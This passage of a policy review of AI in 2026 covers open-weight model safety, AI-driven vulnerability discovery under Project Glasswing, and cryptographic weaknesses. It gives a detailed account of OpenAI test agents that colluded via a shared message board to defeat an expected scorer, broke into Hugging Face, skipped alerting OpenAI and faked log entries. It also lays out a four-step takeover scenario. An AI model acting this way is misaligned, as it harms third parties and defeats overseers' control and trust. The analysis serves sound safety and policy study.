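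A better test of distillation's importance began in October, when Anthropic stopped customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. Zhou describes other defenses Anthropic added. If distillation matters as much as the American official thinks, and if other companies follow Anthropic, the gap should widen during 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a month after these changes with a gap of 64 days, down from 95 for Kimi K3 at its release, but Moonshot could have gathered most of its training data before the changes.

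Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes the campaign against distillation. In an essay quoted in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026), he defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The license for Meta's own newest open model is less permissive, because its restrictions also cover the model's outputs. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), this leaves it unclear whether other developers can safely train on those outputs.

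### Making open releases safer

If people can't prevent capable open models, making them safer becomes more important. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI points out that people who have the weights can often easily undo this training. Many don't need to, because some models don't refuse in the first place. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped the institutes' testers with attacks without objecting.

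OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger of its two open gpt-oss models as dangerous as possible before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained one version on biology problems related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

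This is much better evidence than a test of how often the original model refuses. OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most criminals, so they probably came closer to the limits of what the model can do than an attacker would have in 2025. But the weights will still be available when attackers have better training methods and can connect the model to better tools. The study also covered only two kinds of danger. Because it relied partly on a comparison with existing open models, small increases in danger from one release to the next could add up.

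In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build in a protection that would be harder to remove. They filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data, because a model can't easily reproduce what it never learned. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models still resisted learning it after 10,000 rounds of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model's main training, had usually failed within a few dozen rounds. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

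The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, so the protection is weaker for a model that can search the web. The study also did not show that filtering works at the frontier. Meta's newest open model has 816 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the filtered models, and a model of that size might be able to work out the missing facts from the biology it did learn. Filtering also seems less promising for preventing hacking, since programmers need to understand a security flaw to fix it. And it protects the public only if every developer of the best open models uses it, because one careless company could publish an unfiltered model of the same quality.

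### Companies that have become less open

Meta was once the most prominent defender of open models. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", according to Fortune (2025), partly because it would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights.

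Meta changed direction again in August, when Zuckerberg announced that it would resume some open releases and warned again about the concentration of power. He also said that Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark that two desktop computers can run together. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that the company gave the model extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights.

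Meta cited safety as its reason for holding back in 2025. Safety can't be the whole explanation, because Muse Spark Open, the model it opened in October 2026, is far more capable than anything it had when it became cautious. Competition probably mattered too. Chan notes that Meta had struggled to keep up with rivals that kept their models closed. Meta still keeps its best models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were already available for free.

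The license is also restrictive. According to Lambert, products built on Muse Spark Open must display Meta's branding, and a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to offer the model in its products. Lambert thinks many users will ignore these terms. Other developers set similar revenue limits because they want a share of what cloud companies earn by running their models for customers. This is an understandable way to pay for training, but a product that competes with a large company may then depend on the developer's permission, which advocates of open development wanted to avoid.

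Some Chinese developers have also withheld the weights of some models. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it offered Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in spring 2026 only as online services, according to Epoch AI's data. OpenAI, by contrast, released the weights of gpt-oss, though it has not published those of its best models.

The claim that openness is unavoidable depends on decisions by a few companies, most of them Chinese. Moonshot and Z.ai have good commercial reasons to publish now, because free weights attract developers who would otherwise use an American model. If they took the lead, or if the Chinese government decided that their models were too dangerous to give away, they might stop, and the gap between open models and the frontier could grow from months to years. Public funding would make openness less dependent on such decisions. Mozilla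 reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Governments would have to pay for a new model every few months to keep an open one near the frontier this way.

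## 2026: cyberattack capability as a test of defense

Open models trail the best closed ones by months, so the danger they bring depends partly on what defenders can do in that time. Computer security is a good test of this because people can count flaws, repairs and break-ins. Each camp's standard for adequate policy also implies a prediction about computer security. Supporters of a halt expect a dangerous period before all the important systems are secured. The other camps expect defenders to keep up, but under different conditions. Defensive accelerationists think defenders need a deliberate head start, technical optimists and advocates of open development think wide access to AI is needed, and Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize investment in resilience.

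### Why finding flaws can help either side

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do things its developers never intended, such as read other customers' records. Thieves and developers search for flaws in much the same way, so a better search tool helps both. A developer who finds a flaw first can write a patch, a change that removes it, and send the patch to everyone who uses the program.

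Attackers need only one flaw that the defender has missed. But a program contains a limited number of flaws, so a thorough enough defender could leave none to exploit. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask which of these effects matters more as both sides invest more. They measure the balance by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment that would give an attacker a certain degree of success. If a bank spends $1 million on security and a gang could expect to get in for $100,000, the ratio is 10, and a higher ratio means an easier attack. In their models, the ratio first rises and then falls as both sides invest more, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

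Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it independently with equally good tools. If each finds 10% of the flaws, the defender will have found about one of the attacker's 10, leaving the attacker 9 to use. If each finds 50%, the attacker can use about 25. At 90% the number falls back to about 9, and at 99% to about 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. A half-finished wall is easy to walk around, so finishing it much more than doubles its value.

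The theory doesn't show how close today's software is to the point where defenders start to gain. New versions also keep adding flaws, so defenders may never finish fixing them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that working out which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, because the goal either way is to push it further toward defense.

The example also assumes that defenders repair everything they find. If they repair only a fraction *f* of it, the number of flaws an attacker can use is:

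*n* × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*)

Here *n* is the number of flaws in the program and *p* is the share of them that each side finds. If defenders repair fewer than half of the flaws they find (*f* below one half), the value of the expression rises with *p* until both sides have found every flaw, so better tools for finding flaws always help the attacker more.

AI can write patches too. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used open-source programs, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. If defenders repaired 80% of the flaws they found, as the finalists' systems did with the planted ones, the attacker's supply of flaws would start to shrink once each side found more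 than about 63% of all flaws. Outside a contest, though, the people who maintain a program also have to accept the patch, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it.

Speed also matters. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for flaws as a race between defender and attacker, and points out that a possible attack may not be worth attempting. Suppose a defender takes 10 days on average to find a flaw and an attacker takes 30. If each side's chance of finding it stays constant from day to day, the attacker gets there first a quarter of the time. If the defender would also detect the break-in and fix the flaw within two days, many attackers would look for an easier target.

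### Organizations that don't keep up

Attackers will have plenty of easier targets than the biggest technology companies, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). Those companies invest heavily in security and can use AI to find flaws before they release a program. Organizations that the paper calls "trailing-edge" run old software, employ too few security staff and install security updates late. In a British government survey cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing these updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

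Many of these organizations have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and prefer richer targets. For example, nobody would bother breaking into a small hospital if it took $20,000 of expert work and brought in $5,000 on average. If AI cut the cost to $500, the hospital would become a profitable target, even though its security was no worse than before.

Murphy and Stone expect more spending on defense, but probably only after these organizations have suffered substantial damage. A company that leaks its customers' data rarely has to pay for what the customers lose, so it has little reason to act sooner. Buterin's liability proposals would help with this. Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory is much less reassuring for a hospital that never increases its investment, because the hospital would stay on the part of the curve where attackers gain.

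### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model to selected defenders rather than releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

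One of the first flaws the model found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Developers have since fixed all of these flaws.

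Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust its numbers without seeing the details. Some outside evidence supports Anthropic, though. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated multistep attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests.

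### More reports than repairs

Outsiders can follow only part of the project, the flaws that Anthropic finds in open-source programs. Microsoft or Cisco may repair a flaw in its own products without telling anyone. For open-source software, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's early figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

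| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the programs' maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The 12% figure isn't final, because many of the reports are recent. Some are also false alarms, since nobody outside Anthropic checked 3,225 of them before the maintainers received them. If 12% were the final figure, finding more flaws would help attackers more than defenders, by the arithmetic above.

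VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 repairs. According to *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, 217 is the number of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and advertises its products at the end of its post.

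The evidence better supports VulnCheck's point about the burden on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Of 34 reports about curl, a program for transferring data, the project rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic says outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

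Checking AI findings before reporting them reduces the burden on maintainers but takes a lot of work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates by October. Anthropic then began offering maintainers a scanner that lets them request a search and check the results themselves. This gives more people access to the tool but leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

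Companies that repair their own code patch flaws much faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, companies used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the whole period to November. These companies have paid staff and don't need anyone else's permission to change their code. The difference suggests that defense now depends more on how many people are available to deal with flaws than on how well AI finds them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on institutions. It also suggests that Anthropic may have donated too little money ($4 million) compared with the $100 million it gave in credits, although partners can also use the credits to write patches.

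A patch protects people only after they install it. Moody's found that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Delay may become more dangerous, because attackers can study a patch to see what it fixed, and Murphy and Stone expect them to build attacks sooner with the help of AI.

There is little sign so far that criminals are using the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to the company, and attackers had exploited two of them. The count covers only flaws that were reported to developers, though, and attackers with a similar model could find others and tell nobody. AI agents can carry out real attacks; OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

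### A head start for selected defenders

Project Glasswing gave defenders a powerful tool before attackers had it, which is one important thing defensive accelerationists ask for. Many people who never used the model, Mythos, also benefit. If it finds a flaw in Linux and the developers fix it, a small clinic whose server runs Linux gets the same patch as Google.

But the model finds flaws for whoever has it, so the project protects people only as long as Anthropic keeps it from attackers. This is a problem for d/acc in general. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that most technologies have no fixed tendency toward attack or defense, and that peace depends more on politics than on invention, though it makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology. A clean-air filter is safe to give to everyone, but whether a model like Mythos helps defense depends on who may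 use it, and a single company made that decision.

Buterin wants defense that doesn't require people to trust a central authority. Under Project Glasswing, a hospital that wanted to check its own software needed Anthropic's approval, which is close to the situation Jeremy Howard warned about in 2023. The first group of partners included few organizations in power, water or healthcare. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including some in these industries, which brought the total to about 200. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

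Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people when access is limited, but it does little for a town's water company that runs a control program nobody else uses. Choosing partners this way also favors large organizations, and Anthropic's partners include some of the most powerful companies in the world.

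In October Anthropic opened a program through which security professionals can apply for three levels of access to its most capable models. The program is less restrictive than the original arrangement, though Anthropic still approves each applicant. An advocate of open development could reply that a public model would need no approval. But attackers would have received it on the same day as the maintainers of curl, who were already struggling with the reports.

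This head start was useful, but it was probably too short for open-source software. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and the AI Security Institute had estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Toner's reasoning about adaptation buffers implies that defenders should finish preparing before other models catch up. Seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

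### Thompson's challenge to the normal view

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the journalist Derek Thompson questioned whether people should still treat AI as a normal technology. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI he had seen. He agreed that the economy had fit their forecast so far. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were up even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate.

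Thompson was much more worried about safety. He thought AI differed from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect. He concluded that this could justify "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in June, in their essay on extraordinary intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, by separating two arguments that readers had often treated as one. They forecast slow change in the job market because they expect AI to diffuse slowly. Their view of misuse depends instead on the offense-defense balance and on society's ability to become more resilient.

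Since Thompson had not defined an extraordinary intervention, they proposed three marks:

1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects rather than harm that has happened or that someone has demonstrated.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

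An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. A president's emergency order banning open-weight models before anyone had misused them would have all three, while a law that fined hospitals for hiding past break-ins would have none. The marks help compare measures and show what a government gives up by acting quickly. They don't establish how much danger would justify an extraordinary measure, which is what Thompson and his critics most need to settle.

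Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence that resilience can work comes from earlier tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge amounts of unusual input until something breaks. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. They became mainly defensive, partly because developers can examine their own systems more deeply than outsiders can. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that some past changes were painful, as when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines in the early days of the internet.

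The comparison with fuzzers is helpful but may be too optimistic, because Mythos Preview does things that the older tools could not. It found the flaw in FFmpeg that automated tests had missed five million times. A fuzzer typically shows only that a program crashes, and an expert then has to work out how to turn the crash into an attack. Mythos Preview can often do both jobs without human help. Much of small organizations' protection came from the shortage of such experts.

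The two sides are closer on policy than the word "extraordinary" suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan think that voluntary testing before a release could give defenders more time if governments did it well. They call Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI grant program important but insufficient. They also want security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for experts who report flaws in these systems. Repairs have been slow since then, which supports this view.

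Their three marks also apply awkwardly to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. The decision was precautionary, and it restricted many customers who had done nothing wrong. It did not bypass the normal process of government, but only because no such process existed. A government that imposed the same restriction would have had to defend it in public and perhaps in court.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

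The advantage and the drawbacks of having a lead became clearer in December 2026. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are easy to set but should take a computer too long to solve. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and can't be fixed by correcting code, so banks, websites and phone makers have to switch to different methods.

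The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Three days earlier, the White House cyber office, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had warned the public in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but called for faster upgrades. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum methods use different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. A cryptographer told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

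Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their methods or said which algorithms are weak. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks. They also now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

The secrecy has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes security experts trying to guess from the government's guidance which algorithms to replace first. One inferred that the problem affects a type of cryptography used across much of the web, while a former NSA official told people to stay calm. Soghoian fears that organizations will rush and cause failures that a planned upgrade would avoid. A hospital with two technicians can hardly replace everything at once and would benefit from knowing what to replace first.

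Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet in order to use them. Nobody without access to classified information can say. But even if everyone involved has behaved well, Buterin would be uneasy about this arrangement, because two companies and a few government agencies know how to attack systems that everyone uses, and the public has to trust them not to do it.

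Still, it was probably fortunate that companies with a lead made these discoveries. If the models used to find the weaknesses had been open, anyone could have repeated the work, and there would have been no time for a private warning. Mowshowitz similarly says that some of AI's surprises could be terrifying if closed American models were not well ahead. This counts against the view that releasing a model is safe until someone has shown that it does harm, because nobody could have produced that evidence before these discoveries.

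A lead is valuable only while it lasts, and only if the people who have it warn others. Anthropic and OpenAI need until the first half of 2027 to finish their switch, and most organizations will probably take longer. The best open models may be as little as three months behind the best public ones, though the unreleased models that found the weaknesses could be further ahead. The two companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, that would suggest that others can find them too. Both companies agree with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

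The warning was useful mainly because a replacement already existed. The US standards agency, NIST, began a public search for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024, after researchers around the world had spent years trying to break the candidates. The standards were designed to resist quantum computers, but Anthropic and OpenAI say they also don't share the weaknesses that AI has now found. A few months' warning would have been far too little time to design and test them.

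## July to December 2026: agents out of control and the dispute over slowing down

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep the weaknesses in cryptography secret because they controlled the models that had found them. In July, OpenAI had lost control of some of its AI agents during a test, and the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody was harmed and the damage was small, but several influential people took AI risk more seriously afterward, and some began to argue for slowing AI down.

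### What the agents did

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data and submit it as proof. OpenAI later let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises to find out what had gone wrong. The researchers published their findings on August 26 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

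Some of the exercises were impossible, though the people who wrote them didn't know it, and agents given one of these started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a system that supplied them all with software. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly, so they organized large research projects to find a way around it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a scorer. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise, because the results would help the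 others.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, although Wijk and colleagues found that they recognized it was unethical and outside their assignment. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one of them reasoned, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

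The attack died down on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended. The investigators don't know why so many ended at once. They had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they did not investigate a later break-in at OpenAI itself.

### Which forecasts it affects

The agents acted to get a passing score, much like a model that alters its tests so that a broken program passes. The investigators saw no sign that they were trying to deceive people rather than the scorer, so the incident is not an example of the hidden murder plots that Belrose expected training to remove. It is harder to reconcile with the hope that well-behaved AI systems will keep rogue ones in check, because hundreds of agents came across others that were breaking the rules and nearly all of them helped the rule-breakers. But nobody had asked them to report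 misconduct, and a model trained as a monitor might do better.

One of the investigators drew a much more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately to steal answers. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating involved one agent editing a test. Compared with that, she thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to AI taking over. She describes how the rest might happen:

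1. A group of agents keeps a hidden operation running inside an AI company.
2. It draws in newer and more capable models and weakens the systems that are supposed to detect it.
3. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group controls how the company develops its next models.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on those models, which makes it possible for the group to seize power.

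Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027, but she doesn't predict a takeover by then. Her 50% figure is based on impression rather than measurement. The later steps require the company to fail to notice the operation for a long time while its models keep changing.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, deny that the incident is evidence of rogue AI. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever the context has started and can't ask whether a plan still makes sense. They argue that a truly general intelligence given an impossible exercise would question the exercise. That may well describe what went wrong, but many of the agents noticed that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment and carried on anyway. If AI can't reconsider a bad plan, that is another reason to be careful about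 what it can access.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed

The incident was awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan, who had originally forecast that people would stay in control throughout. Computer security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning. In a September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that both groups were partly right. They think known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but that controlling more capable agents will require companies and governments to invest in better methods. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) similarly reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent such incidents as agents improve.

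They concede three mistakes in their 2025 essay, including paying too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and being too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The concession about precautions is serious because they had relied on companies' self-interest to keep AI under control, and OpenAI had plenty of reason to avoid an embarrassing crime.

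The third mistake was to understate how uneven AI's abilities are. A model that is bad at booking flights can be excellent at breaking into computers, so a forecast based on AI's general usefulness may badly underestimate one dangerous skill. Kapoor and Narayanan now think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between offense and defense in computer security, and they want urgent action before this is certain.

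They hold what they call the continuity hypothesis, that AI's dangerous behavior becomes obvious while the harm is still small. OpenAI's agents were far from causing serious damage and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public still reacted fiercely. If that pattern holds, society can correct its mistakes as it goes.

The incident fits this hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A list of known incidents leaves out those nobody noticed, so it will always make it seem that AI gets caught early. The agents also weren't trying very hard to hide from people. At least 20% of those the investigators studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their work, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries. Cotra says the investigators discovered this on their second-to-last day. She expects later groups of agents to hide their actions better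 and doubts that there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

A warning also has to come early enough for people to act on it. If a company needed a year to build good controls and its agents became ten times as dangerous in that time, the controls would arrive too late even with gradual progress.

Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Hugging Face could then recover the cost of the break-in from OpenAI. They also want investment in research on controlling more capable agents, in tools that put existing research to use, and in changes within companies to make sure people use those tools. A monitoring program doesn't help if a team rushing through a test leaves it off. They think standards for how AI companies organize themselves should be a key way to slow frontier AI development to a safer pace.

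Kapoor and Narayanan would still rather spend additional money on control than on alignment. The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that control without alignment would fail against AI far more capable than people. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle that dispute, because ordinary controls would have stopped these agents. They also want defenses against other specific dangers, including biological weapons and military AI, which Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay left out.

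### Whether the thesis still rules anything out

Some critics, including the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, think the thesis that AI is a normal technology has been reduced to a truism. If agents can escape from a test, attack another company and still count as normal technology, it is hard to see what would count as abnormal. Thompson's long list of what the thesis treats as normal includes speculative bubbles, monopolies that governments have to break up or restrain, lost jobs, and an early period of chaos over safety before regulation catches up. A friendly review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes "normal technology" as a phrase that "can contain multitudes".

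Other people think "normal" is the wrong word. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan expects AI to automate a large and growing share of human work, which would be highly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that by "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable.

The critics have a good case against the name, but the forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy is not a truism, since Kokotajlo, for one, disputes it. Kapoor and Narayanan have also agreed that the deployment of strong AGI within a decade would count against it.

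The weak form of the continuity hypothesis is close to a truism, since almost every dangerous technology has had small failures before its large ones. The strong form, which Cotra disputes, is that the small failures will come early enough, and be visible enough, for people to prevent the large ones. The clearest evidence against the strong form would be a disaster, so a government can't wait for that evidence before deciding how far to trust it.

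### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

The same incident persuaded the head of a leading AI company to call for slower progress. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

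Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. He also thinks a group of agents no better aligned than OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

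His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because some agreements of this kind between competitors are legally difficult.
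3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep export controls on China and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

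Amodei considers AI policy adequate if safety work keeps up with what AI can do and outsiders can confirm that it does. Like those who want to halt or limit AI development, he worries about its speed, but he would let it continue without a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe.

One company can't gain much time by slowing down alone. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and starts working at half speed. After a year it has made six months' progress, the rival has made twelve, and the lead is gone. If the leading American companies all worked at half speed, the best open models would make up their three-month gap in about six months, unless their developers slowed down too for lack of American models to learn from. So to get the year or two that Amodei wants, the United States would probably need an agreement with China, the hardest of his three steps.

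Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Amodei even argues for a coordinated plan on the grounds that it would let companies work on safety without giving up their commercial position.

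Legislation would partly answer Karpf, since a government rather than Anthropic would then set the pace. But the evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Although Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, they admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

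### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further than Amodei in one respect by arguing, in *People must remain in control of the future*, for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They reason that even perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up that control.

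The limits would rise over time, as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This resembles the halt-or-limit standard, except that companies would start from an agreed limit and raise it step by step.

A limit on intelligence needs a way to measure intelligence. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this could help in pacing the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ, its perplexity is:

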